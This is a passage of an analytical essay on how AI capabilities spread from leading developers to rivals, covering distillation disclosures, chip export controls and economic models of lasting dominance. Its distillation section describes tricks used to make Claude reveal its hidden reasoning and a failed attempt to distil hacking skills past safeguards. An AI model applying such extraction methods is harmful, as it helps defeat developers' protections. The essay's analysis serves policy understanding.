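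| Channel | What the follower gets | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A method | Weeks to months after publication |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including what failed | About a year |
| Open-weight releases | A finished model | None after release |
| Knowing that something is possible | Confidence that a search will pay off | Four months in the best-known case |
| Distillation | Examples of how the leader's model solves problems | A day to start collecting, then weeks or months to train |
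| Theft of weights | A finished model | Hours to copy |

Followers use several of these channels at once, so nobody knows how much longer the Chinese lag of six to eight months would be if any one channel were closed.

### Papers, people and open models

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the main ideas in AI spread too freely for anyone to keep them to themselves. Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on public servers in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, outsiders took only weeks to produce versions that followed instructions, handled images or ran on cheaper computers. A Google engineer wrote in a memo that also leaked, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." But Anthropic's $17 billion quarter suggests that a delay of several months before rivals catch up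 can be enough to protect a leader's business.

Dotterrer's best examples are also rather old. Google published the transformer in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI described how it trained models with human feedback, but the leading American developers now publish much less about their best models. Many of the useful recent papers come from followers. DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and other Chinese companies built on it within months. The paper helped them catch up with DeepSeek, but it was also available to leaders such as OpenAI.

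Staff who change employers bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and about a year later it had a model near the top of Artificial Analysis' index. The new staff don't explain all of that progress, because Meta also had plenty of chips. Fewer people take such knowledge from the United States to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for living costs, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek managed without many returnees. Almost half of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied only in China, according to the Modern War Institute.

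Open-weight releases can help American companies as well. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines used the outputs of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own Inkling model. But the leaders don't release the weights of their best models, so open-weight releases mostly spread the advances of companies that are already behind.

### Knowing that it can be done

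OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It hid the model's full reasoning and didn't publish the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well.

A demonstration like o1 mainly removes risk. Suppose one of 20 possible methods works, and each costs $50 million to test. On average, a developer will have to test 10.5 of them to find the right one, which costs $525 million. Knowing that one of them works rules out spending $1 billion and finding nothing, but it doesn't reduce the average cost. A clue that narrows the list to four methods cuts that average to $125 million. Clues can come from a product's price and speed, from a former employee, or from the model's own answers.

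### The distillation disclosures of 2026

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The practice is common and often innocent. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that DeepSeek trained separate versions of its V4 model for different subjects and then distilled them into one. Distillation is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

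In a memo released on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing its intellectual property this way, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Just Security notes that Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused more companies and reported much larger numbers.

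| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none given | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none given | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none given | 400,000 in 20 days |

In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Either the campaign grew enormously in its last weeks or the June count missed most of it.

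The companies mainly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic normally hides. Alibaba allegedly added an instruction to every request that made Claude include its reasoning in the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Both also passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

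None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The strongest objections came from other American companies. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

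### How much does distillation help?

The US government thinks distillation helps rivals a great deal. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' strategy. They allege that distillation shortened the companies' development times and that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

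The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1, but most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1 and could have helped only with later updates. The advisory also doesn't estimate how much worse any Chinese model would have been without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider industry.

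Experiments show that a weaker model can learn a lot from a stronger model's reasoning, at least when the weaker model starts with very little ability. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3%. On the harder MATH test, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions, and 11% after training on final answers alone.

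Much of the large gain in arithmetic probably came from abilities the small model already had but that its earlier training hadn't brought out, since Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model scores about 78%. A company such as Alibaba starts from a far stronger model, and no public study has measured how much such a company gains. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" but gives no figures. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and its case for them is stronger if Chinese progress depends on American models.

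Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a model a useful start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the models they distill would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for big companies with their own data. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, accepts that a large number of exchanges with these models could help with the later stages of training, but considers the number a crude measure of their value.

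These sceptics are probably right that Chinese companies would keep progressing without distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on one coding test in October, which is hard to achieve by imitation alone. But distillation is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it helps only a little. If each exchange cost 10 cents, Alibaba's 151 million would have cost about $15 million, or a third of 1% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in six months.

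### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would be faster still. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a fast office connection in a little over two hours. The best-documented thefts have involved technical files rather than weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

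A follower that steals the leader's model catches up only briefly, because the leader still has better methods and is already training its next model. The theft would hurt the leader for longer if the stolen model could do AI research, because it would also speed up the follower's later work.

### Can a follower skip the steps in between?

Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the 2025 study of compute bottlenecks, doubts that self-improvement would secure a leader's position. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to build its own equivalent of GPT-9, without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

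The follower in this example uses the leader's model to do research, which goes further than copying its answers. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba has already used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime has used it to launch and monitor training runs.

OpenAI can use GPT-8 from the day it is finished, while customers, including the follower, have to wait for its release. If OpenAI keeps the model in-house for three months and each generation takes four months to build, OpenAI will finish GPT-9 a month after the follower starts on its own version. Whitfill thinks the follower would end up in front, but it would need more compute or better ideas to get ahead. Whitfill's argument does show that a follower's delay needn't accumulate, because a company that missed two generations can start again from the third.

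To prevent this, a leader can keep its best model in-house and sell a weaker one, sell finished products instead of access to a general model, or limit how much each customer can use. Usage limits are hard to enforce because a rival can spread its use across many accounts. Alibaba allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which an ordinary customer's coding agents might also make.

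The leader can also forbid customers to train competing models on its model's outputs, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Alibaba's alleged campaign suggests that this does little to deter a company outside the reach of American courts, but it does deter companies that obey the rules. Sequoia Capital, which invests in start-ups, complains that an American developer may legally learn from a Chinese open model but not from GPT or Claude. The prohibition may therefore slow American start-ups more than the Chinese companies it is meant to stop.

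One leading developer's caution is of limited use unless the others are equally careful. Withholding a model fails if a close rival sells one that is nearly as good. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

### Separate discoveries

Rivals can also make the same advance independently. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and haven't named the algorithms.

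If two companies reach such results separately, neither can keep a lead just by guarding its secrets. Similar models, trained on similar data with similar amounts of compute, will often be able to make the same discovery at about the same time. But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. The companies could announce their results jointly only because both had found something, and if only one had, it might have kept quiet. They also haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses or how many weeks apart they found them.

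### Does diffusion speed up when research does?

Suppose the quality of the leader's software doubles every three months, and each advance takes six months to reach a follower. The leader's software is then four times as good as the follower's. If AI makes the leader's research eight times as fast, the new gap depends on how the six-month delay changes.

| New delay | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
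| Six months (diffusion doesn't speed up) | about 65,000 times |
| Three months (twice as fast) | 256 times |
| Three weeks (eight times as fast) | 4 times |

Channels that depend on people will hardly speed up. Kokotajlo expected much the same of leaks and spying. A researcher who changes jobs still has to give notice, move house and explain things to new colleagues at the speed of conversation. If AI systems, which can't leave to join a competitor as staff can, make most of the discoveries, departing staff will also know a smaller share of them.

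Advances could reach rivals much faster through channels that AI runs. AI systems can read every new paper on the day it appears, test the methods and reverse-engineer a competitor's product. Distillation is already largely automatic. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning, and then used the successful tricks on a larger scale. If both sides have equally good AI, it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because copiers start with clues that the inventor didn't have.

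But a follower's AI is by definition worse than the leader's. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind still has no AI that does research as well as the best people. Such a project would copy the leader's work faster than people do now, but much more slowly than the leader produced it. It would also need time and chips to train its own model. The most likely result is near the middle row of the table, where the follower is fewer months behind than today but the capability gap is much larger.

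### What lengthens the delay

Hiding a model's reasoning can make distillation harder. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences on three benchmarks. Removing the reasoning was the only one that made much difference, and only on one mathematics test, where it cut the effectiveness of distillation by about half. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but they still learned something.

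A developer can also alter its model's reasoning to make it bad training material. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a model reasoned properly and then rewrote its reasoning for this purpose. Two student models got worse after training on the result. Asking the model for unhelpful reasoning from the start had almost no effect. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a customer suspected by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

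Security measures such as identity checks make access harder. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. Resellers run networks of accounts and replace each account as soon as a developer bans it. Some also sell saved conversations with Claude to companies, which then never have to contact Anthropic.

Keeping a model in-house is more effective, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. The delay gained Anthropic about two months. By early September the American agencies had alleged that Moonshot used Fable 5's outputs to train Kimi K3.

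Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, slow a follower's use of a method it has already learned. If a training run takes the leader two months on 100,000 chips, a follower with 25,000 similar chips needs eight months, even if it learns the method on the first day. Large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, according to Anthropic. Some restricted chips have reached China despite the controls, and in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters relied mainly on chips of that generation, according to the Modern War Institute.

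## When does a temporary lead become lasting economic dominance?

A temporary lead becomes lasting dominance if being ahead helps the leader improve faster than its rivals can copy it. This could happen if the leader uses its AI to build better AI. Even if AI never did any research, it could also happen if the leader spent its higher income on chips that its rivals can't afford.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when the income gap keeps widening and nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world, the term describes only an economic position. A country could have this advantage without the military power, or the wish, to coerce anybody.

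### Three gaps between a leader and a follower

Sytsma models two blocs, each a country or a group of countries, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. The leader begins with a head start of three to 24 months, and Sytsma calculates how three gaps between the blocs change after that. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more AI its chips and data centres can run.

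All the gaps are natural logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader is ahead by a factor of 2, and 4.6 means a factor of 100. If x is the technology gap and z the deployment gap, then once the head start is over and while there are enough chips,

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

λₓ and λ_z are each gap's own tendency to close or widen. Copying makes λₓ negative, and a value of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in five years. If better AI speeds up AI research by enough to outweigh copying, λₓ is positive. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much more a bloc uses AI when the AI gets better.

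If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z. A leader whose technology is twice as good, and whose deployed AI triples its effective labour per person, then has six times the follower's income. If investment responds slowly, the leader's income starts at about 3.5 times the follower's and rises towards six times as the leader builds more factories and offices.

Some of these gaps are already large. Private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2024, compared with roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that Claude use was 4.6 times what population would predict in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria. But any improvement to the model from Singapore's heavy use goes to an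 American company. A country gets the benefit of β only if the developer is domestic, and that developer can also learn from customers abroad.

### When do the gaps close?

With plentiful chips, both gaps shrink to nothing if two conditions hold:

λₓ + λ_z < 0

λₓλ_z − βρ > 0

These are the trace and the determinant of the two equations' coefficient matrix. The first condition requires that the gaps, taken together, tend to close. The second requires that tendency to be stronger than the loop in which better AI leads to wider use, which in turn leads to better AI. Neither condition depends on the size of the initial lead. In this model, any lead disappears if both conditions hold and grows without limit if either fails.

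When λₓ and λ_z both equal λ, the long-run growth rates of the gaps (the eigenvalues) are λ ± √(βρ). In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, where leads erode quickly, λ is −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the rates are about −0.18 and −0.32. Both are negative, so gaps shrink, and even at the slower rate a gap halves in about four years.

In the "development flywheel" case, copying is almost as fast, with both λs at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The growth rates are −0.2 ± 0.9, or +0.7 and −1.1 a year. The positive rate eventually dominates, and at 0.7 the gaps about double every year. Because the gaps are logarithms, the actual ratios grow faster than exponentially. The table shows a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment.

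| Years | Leader's technology, relative to the follower's | Leader's income, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 5 | 23 times | 550 times |

No AI has to improve itself for this to happen. The leader's AI improves only because more people use it.

### Turning income into chips

The flywheel would soon run short of chips. Once it does, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap in the first equation. How fast the hardware gap grows depends on μ, which measures how strongly a higher income leads to more spending on chips and data centres. λ_h is the hardware gap's own tendency to close as the follower builds capacity. If investment is quick and copying makes λₓ negative, the gaps widen when

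βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ)

In this loop, income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, use improves the technology, and better technology raises income. With the flywheel case's values (λ_h = −0.2 and μ = 0.1), the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gaps still widen, but much more slowly, based on the growth rates implied by Sytsma's equations.

| Case | Growth rate with plentiful chips | Growth rate with scarce chips |
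|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | +0.70 | +0.15 |

A chip shortage therefore protects the follower, at least for a while. In the "stable gap" case, only the shortage stops the leader from widening its lead. But this protection fails if the leader can buy additional chips faster than the follower can.

With the flywheel case's other values unchanged, the loop sustains itself only if μ is above about 0.036. In Sytsma's calibration, that means investing roughly 3.6% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of GDP in late 2025. Sytsma's upper limit of 10% represents a wartime mobilisation.

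Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop, which can apply to a country's GDP or to one company's revenue. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises a company's revenue by 2%, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.3%. Then 1% more compute raises revenue by 0.6%, and each round of reinvestment produces a smaller gain than the last. If that figure were above 1%, reinvestment alone would make progress accelerate. They say such effects are already happening inside AI companies, but rivals can reinvest too. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue both grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, so neither would have pulled away from the other if they reinvested at the same rate.

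### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The runs covered four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps tend to close | 844 | 21% |
| Gaps tend to widen, but income gap stays below 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
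| Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years | 2,024 | 51% |

If a leader and a follower start with equal economies, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become 100 times as large in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

As the two conditions imply, a longer head start hardly changed the share of runs in which the gap closed, but it gave the leader more time to reach a 100-fold gap. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached that gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. Slow investment delayed the widening but couldn't reverse it.

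Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λₓ, meaning that the leader's technology lead reinforced itself. Another 80 got there by reinvesting in hardware. Only two did so by the flywheel alone, because hardware usually ran short first. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years for the self-reinforcing runs and about 14.5 years for the others. Some of the self-reinforcing runs took only three years.

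### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma reran the 100-fold cases with the follower intervening once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more capacity. Another, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, procurement rules and similar barriers. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the full 20 years.

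| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well in the other cases because it weakens several links in the loop between income, chips and learning. When a technological lead reinforces itself, the same measures usually delay the 100-fold gap by about a year. Starting earlier helps, but even early, strong denial prevents only about a quarter of these cases.

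The low figure for self-reinforcing cases depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed denial would be. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, while the sampled values go up to 0.5, so it can make the technology gap start closing by itself only where λₓ started below 0.06. A policy that could halt most of the leader's research would do much better, if such a policy exists.

Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the self-reinforcing cases better than the others. In the other cases, strong denial saved three times as many followers as weak denial, and it worked about as well when it started somewhat later. The 92.8% figure is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which says that no feasible policy can restore the balance. Either those leads were not yet decisive at five-fold, or strong denial is not feasible.

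A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may well be unable to deny the leader chips, since it would have to control something the leader needs. A bloc that included the Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines, but most countries have nothing comparable. So far, the leader has been the one using export controls.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The simulations show what the equations imply for many combinations of values, but not how likely those combinations are. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a lead was self-reinforcing across 62.5% of the range by assumption. About 78% of the runs in that part of the range should have reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest. If λₓ had only a 10% chance of being positive, the overall share of runs reaching that gap would be about 13% instead of 51%.

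Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60% chance that r is above 1 does not by itself support Sytsma's range. The parameter r describes how fast AI can improve when it does all the research, whereas λₓ is what remains after rivals have copied what they can, so λₓ could be negative even if r is well above 1.

The range of copying rates also seems to understate how quickly followers can copy the leader. Even at the fastest rate, −0.30, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based that rate on how quickly ordinary research loses its value, but most AI advances have reached rivals within a year. If copying halved the leader's advantage each year, λₓ would be about −0.7 before any self-reinforcement. In the flywheel case with scarce chips, that would cut the growth rate from 0.15 to about 0.02.

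Sytsma's values for β are also generous. At the middle of the range, 0.5, a bloc with 2.7 times as much deployed AI would gain about 65% a year in technology from learning by use alone. No published evidence on user data shows an effect close to that size. Sytsma chose wide ranges for β and ρ and acknowledges that they have no empirical precedent.

Some "divergent" outcomes are very mild. In the 1,132 runs where gaps tended to widen without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. The income gap between the United States and Western Europe has been about that size for decades.

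At the other extreme, the equations produce impossibly large gaps because the feedback never weakens. Suppose the leader's technology starts 2.7 times as good as the follower's (a gap of 1) and λₓ is 0.5. After ten years the gap is 148, so the leader's technology is about 10⁶⁴ times as good.

Sytsma's calculation for the upper limit of 0.5 supports much slower growth in the gap. It assumes that the leader's software improves four times as fast as before, that half of this matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying. This gives the leader a constant advantage of about 0.5 a year, which would widen the gap from 1 to 6 (a factor of about 400) in ten years. Using 0.5 as λₓ in the equation makes the advantage compound instead. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some runaway gaps would settle at a very large but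 finite size.

The model also has no trade in goods, no third countries and no alliances, so a follower can't team up with another country or buy the leader's robots and reverse-engineer them. Relaxing the assumption that AI can replace all human labour matters less. If people remain useful, extra AI adds less to income at first, which slows divergence but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The equations are more useful than the percentages. They show that a country could keep a lead without an intelligence explosion, but that fast copying or slow reinvestment would prevent this. They don't give good grounds for putting the chance of dominance at about 50%.

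### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson uses economic growth theory to examine a similar question in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Together with better technology, this could make growth speed up as the economy gets larger.

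Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 5% a year.

| Years | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% a year | 60% |
| 10 | 10% a year | 67% |
| 18 | 50% a year | 86% |
| 19.8 | 500% a year | 98% |

The leader only needs a larger economy to begin with, not better technology. Its share passes 86% only once it is growing by more than 50% a year, so the argument depends on extraordinarily fast growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this. The studies collected by the Council of Economic Advisers mostly predict that AI will add between 1% and 45% to output over about a decade, but they assume that AI can't do everything people do. For AI that can, the Council cites a calculation by Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year.

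The first difficulty for the argument is trade among the other countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to win this way. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70%. But for its share to rise eightfold, Britain must have started below 12.5%, so the example doesn't show that a country can get past half. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

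No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent ASML's machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a country growing fast enough could recover quickly even if its output fell to a third, or could cut its ties gradually. A country that could survive without trade could also demand better terms. Such a quick recovery is plausible if the economy doubles every few months, but the country would have to accept the loss before it knew such growth was coming.

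Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to discover each technology, but other countries can copy it by buying the product and taking it apart. American AI companies would also have good reason to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany and could build more there. If several American companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the profit.

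Copying also makes the leader's position less secure than its head start suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a leader and a follower, distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the leader could stop work before the follower caught up. The second can be much shorter, because the follower is repeating discoveries others have already made.

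To prevent this, a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort of this kind. Davidson suggests this might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the state or, more probably, if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chips to shut out authoritarian countries.

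A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would be a much weaker check on a leading country once AI does the research, because human staff and spies would have few secrets to pass on. The commenter concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument doesn't address copying by customers, who would still have the robots. The small nation would also need minerals, machines and chips from countries that could see what it was doing and raise their prices.

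Davidson's members-only blocs may also be unstable. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. A shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could forbid its regions to break away.

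The two models differ on who could win. In Sytsma's, a bloc's economic size doesn't matter, so a small country with slightly better AI could pull away from a large one. In Davidson's, size makes a country grow faster, so a small leader would first have to become large. Sytsma's model fits software better, since one good AI model can run anywhere. Davidson's is a better fit for mines, power stations and factories, and an economy a hundred times as large as its rivals' would need many of them.

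### A company, or the solar system

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion of machines that could build copies of themselves, the machines would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in nine months.

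Davidson estimates that soon after AI matched people at all work, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that pace, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later came to see faster doubling as more likely, because the company would already have gone through a software intelligence explosion and would have much better AI to design the machines. The company would still need its government not to intervene while it acquired an industrial base that could be used to make weapons.

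Even a country that did outgrow the world might not stay ahead. Once its technology reached physical limits, it would stop improving and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could keep its economic dominance by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the rest would keep its position after losing its technological lead. A country with 60% of output might get only 60% of that energy, unless being first allowed it to take nearly everything, which Davidson leaves open.

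## What could restore competition once AI exceeds human ability?

Several forces could restore competition after AI exceeds human ability, but most would take a year or more. Other states could sabotage the leading developer's data centres within days, and its electricity suppliers or the companies that rent it chips could act just as quickly. If none of them acts, the leader may have several months to stop its rivals from ever catching up.

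Today followers keep up partly by hiring the leader's researchers and copying its products. Once AI does the research, staff will have few secrets to take with them. A LessWrong commenter on Tom Davidson's essay about outgrowing the world says that a developer further into an intelligence explosion would probably be much harder to hack. Customers will still be able to take the leader's products apart, but in his Forethought essay Davidson raises the possibility of American companies telling their AI systems not to help foreigners copy new technology. A German manufacturer might then build the leader's robots for years without learning to design one.

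High profits normally attract challengers too. But a challenger would need AI systems that can do research, and if only the leader has good ones, it can refuse to rent them out.

### When software reaches its limits

There is a limit to what a given set of chips can do, however good the software. Once the leader's software gets close to that limit, a follower on the same path catches up after a delay equal to the leader's head start.

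The table continues the earlier example in which two developers have equal chips, the leader automates its research three months before the follower, and r, the returns to software research, is 1.2. Here software can improve at most a millionfold, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's estimate.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software | Follower's software | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
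| 3 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 590 | 11 | 55 |
| 8.2 | 1 million | 160 | about 6,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 5,700 | 170 |
| 11.2 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |

The gap exceeds a thousandfold for only about six weeks and disappears within a year. If the limit were ten billion times further away, the leader would reach it less than a month later, but the largest gap would be more than ten trillionfold. Real software would improve more slowly as it neared the limit, so the largest gap should be smaller in practice.

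If r is 1, the gap never exceeds 8, but the leader needs 20 months to reach the nearer limit and more than four years to reach the farther one. Steady progress therefore produces a small gap that can last for years, instead of the huge gap that closes fairly soon when progress accelerates.

If the leader used its months-long lead to design better chips, or to buy most of the new ones, it could still be ahead after the follower's software had caught up.

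### Chips, electricity and experiments

A developer that rents its computers can lose access to them within hours. Anthropic, for example, buys computing capacity from its competitor SpaceX. The contract presumably doesn't let SpaceX cut Anthropic off at will, but a government could order SpaceX to do so. The possibility of a cutoff is a powerful check on a leading developer that still depends on other people's data centres and power stations, but it becomes much weaker once the developer owns both, or once hospitals and the army rely on its AI and nobody dares to switch it off.

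Companies that supply the machines that make new chips have less power at first, because the leader can keep improving its software on the chips it already has. They can bargain when the leader wants more chips. In a standard bargaining model, each side gets what it could earn without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose the leader's AI and ASML's engineers could together develop a lithography machine worth $100 billion. Without a deal, ASML could earn $60 billion by waiting for the follower, and the leader could earn $10 billion by slowly building its own machine. The deal adds the remaining $30 billion, so ASML gets $75 billion and the leader gets $25 billion.

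But if the leader can stop the follower from catching up, ASML has no other buyer to wait for, and its share falls to $45 billion. ASML's bargaining power therefore depends on having a second buyer.

The leader could also try to buy ASML, hire its engineers or pay its suppliers to supply the leader instead. Bypassing ASML would still take time, even for a much better designer, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output and some of what its engineers know is not written down.

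Experiments slow the leader in a similar way. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts that research will speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Suppose a new weapon needs two years of design and one year of testing. AI that thinks 100 times as fast can finish the design in about a week, but the tests still take a year. A follower three months behind will be three-quarters of the way through the same tests when the leader finishes. Better simulations, or many tests run side by side, would shorten the delay, so slow experiments protect followers only while the leader has no faster way to get the results.

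### Trade and pooled compute

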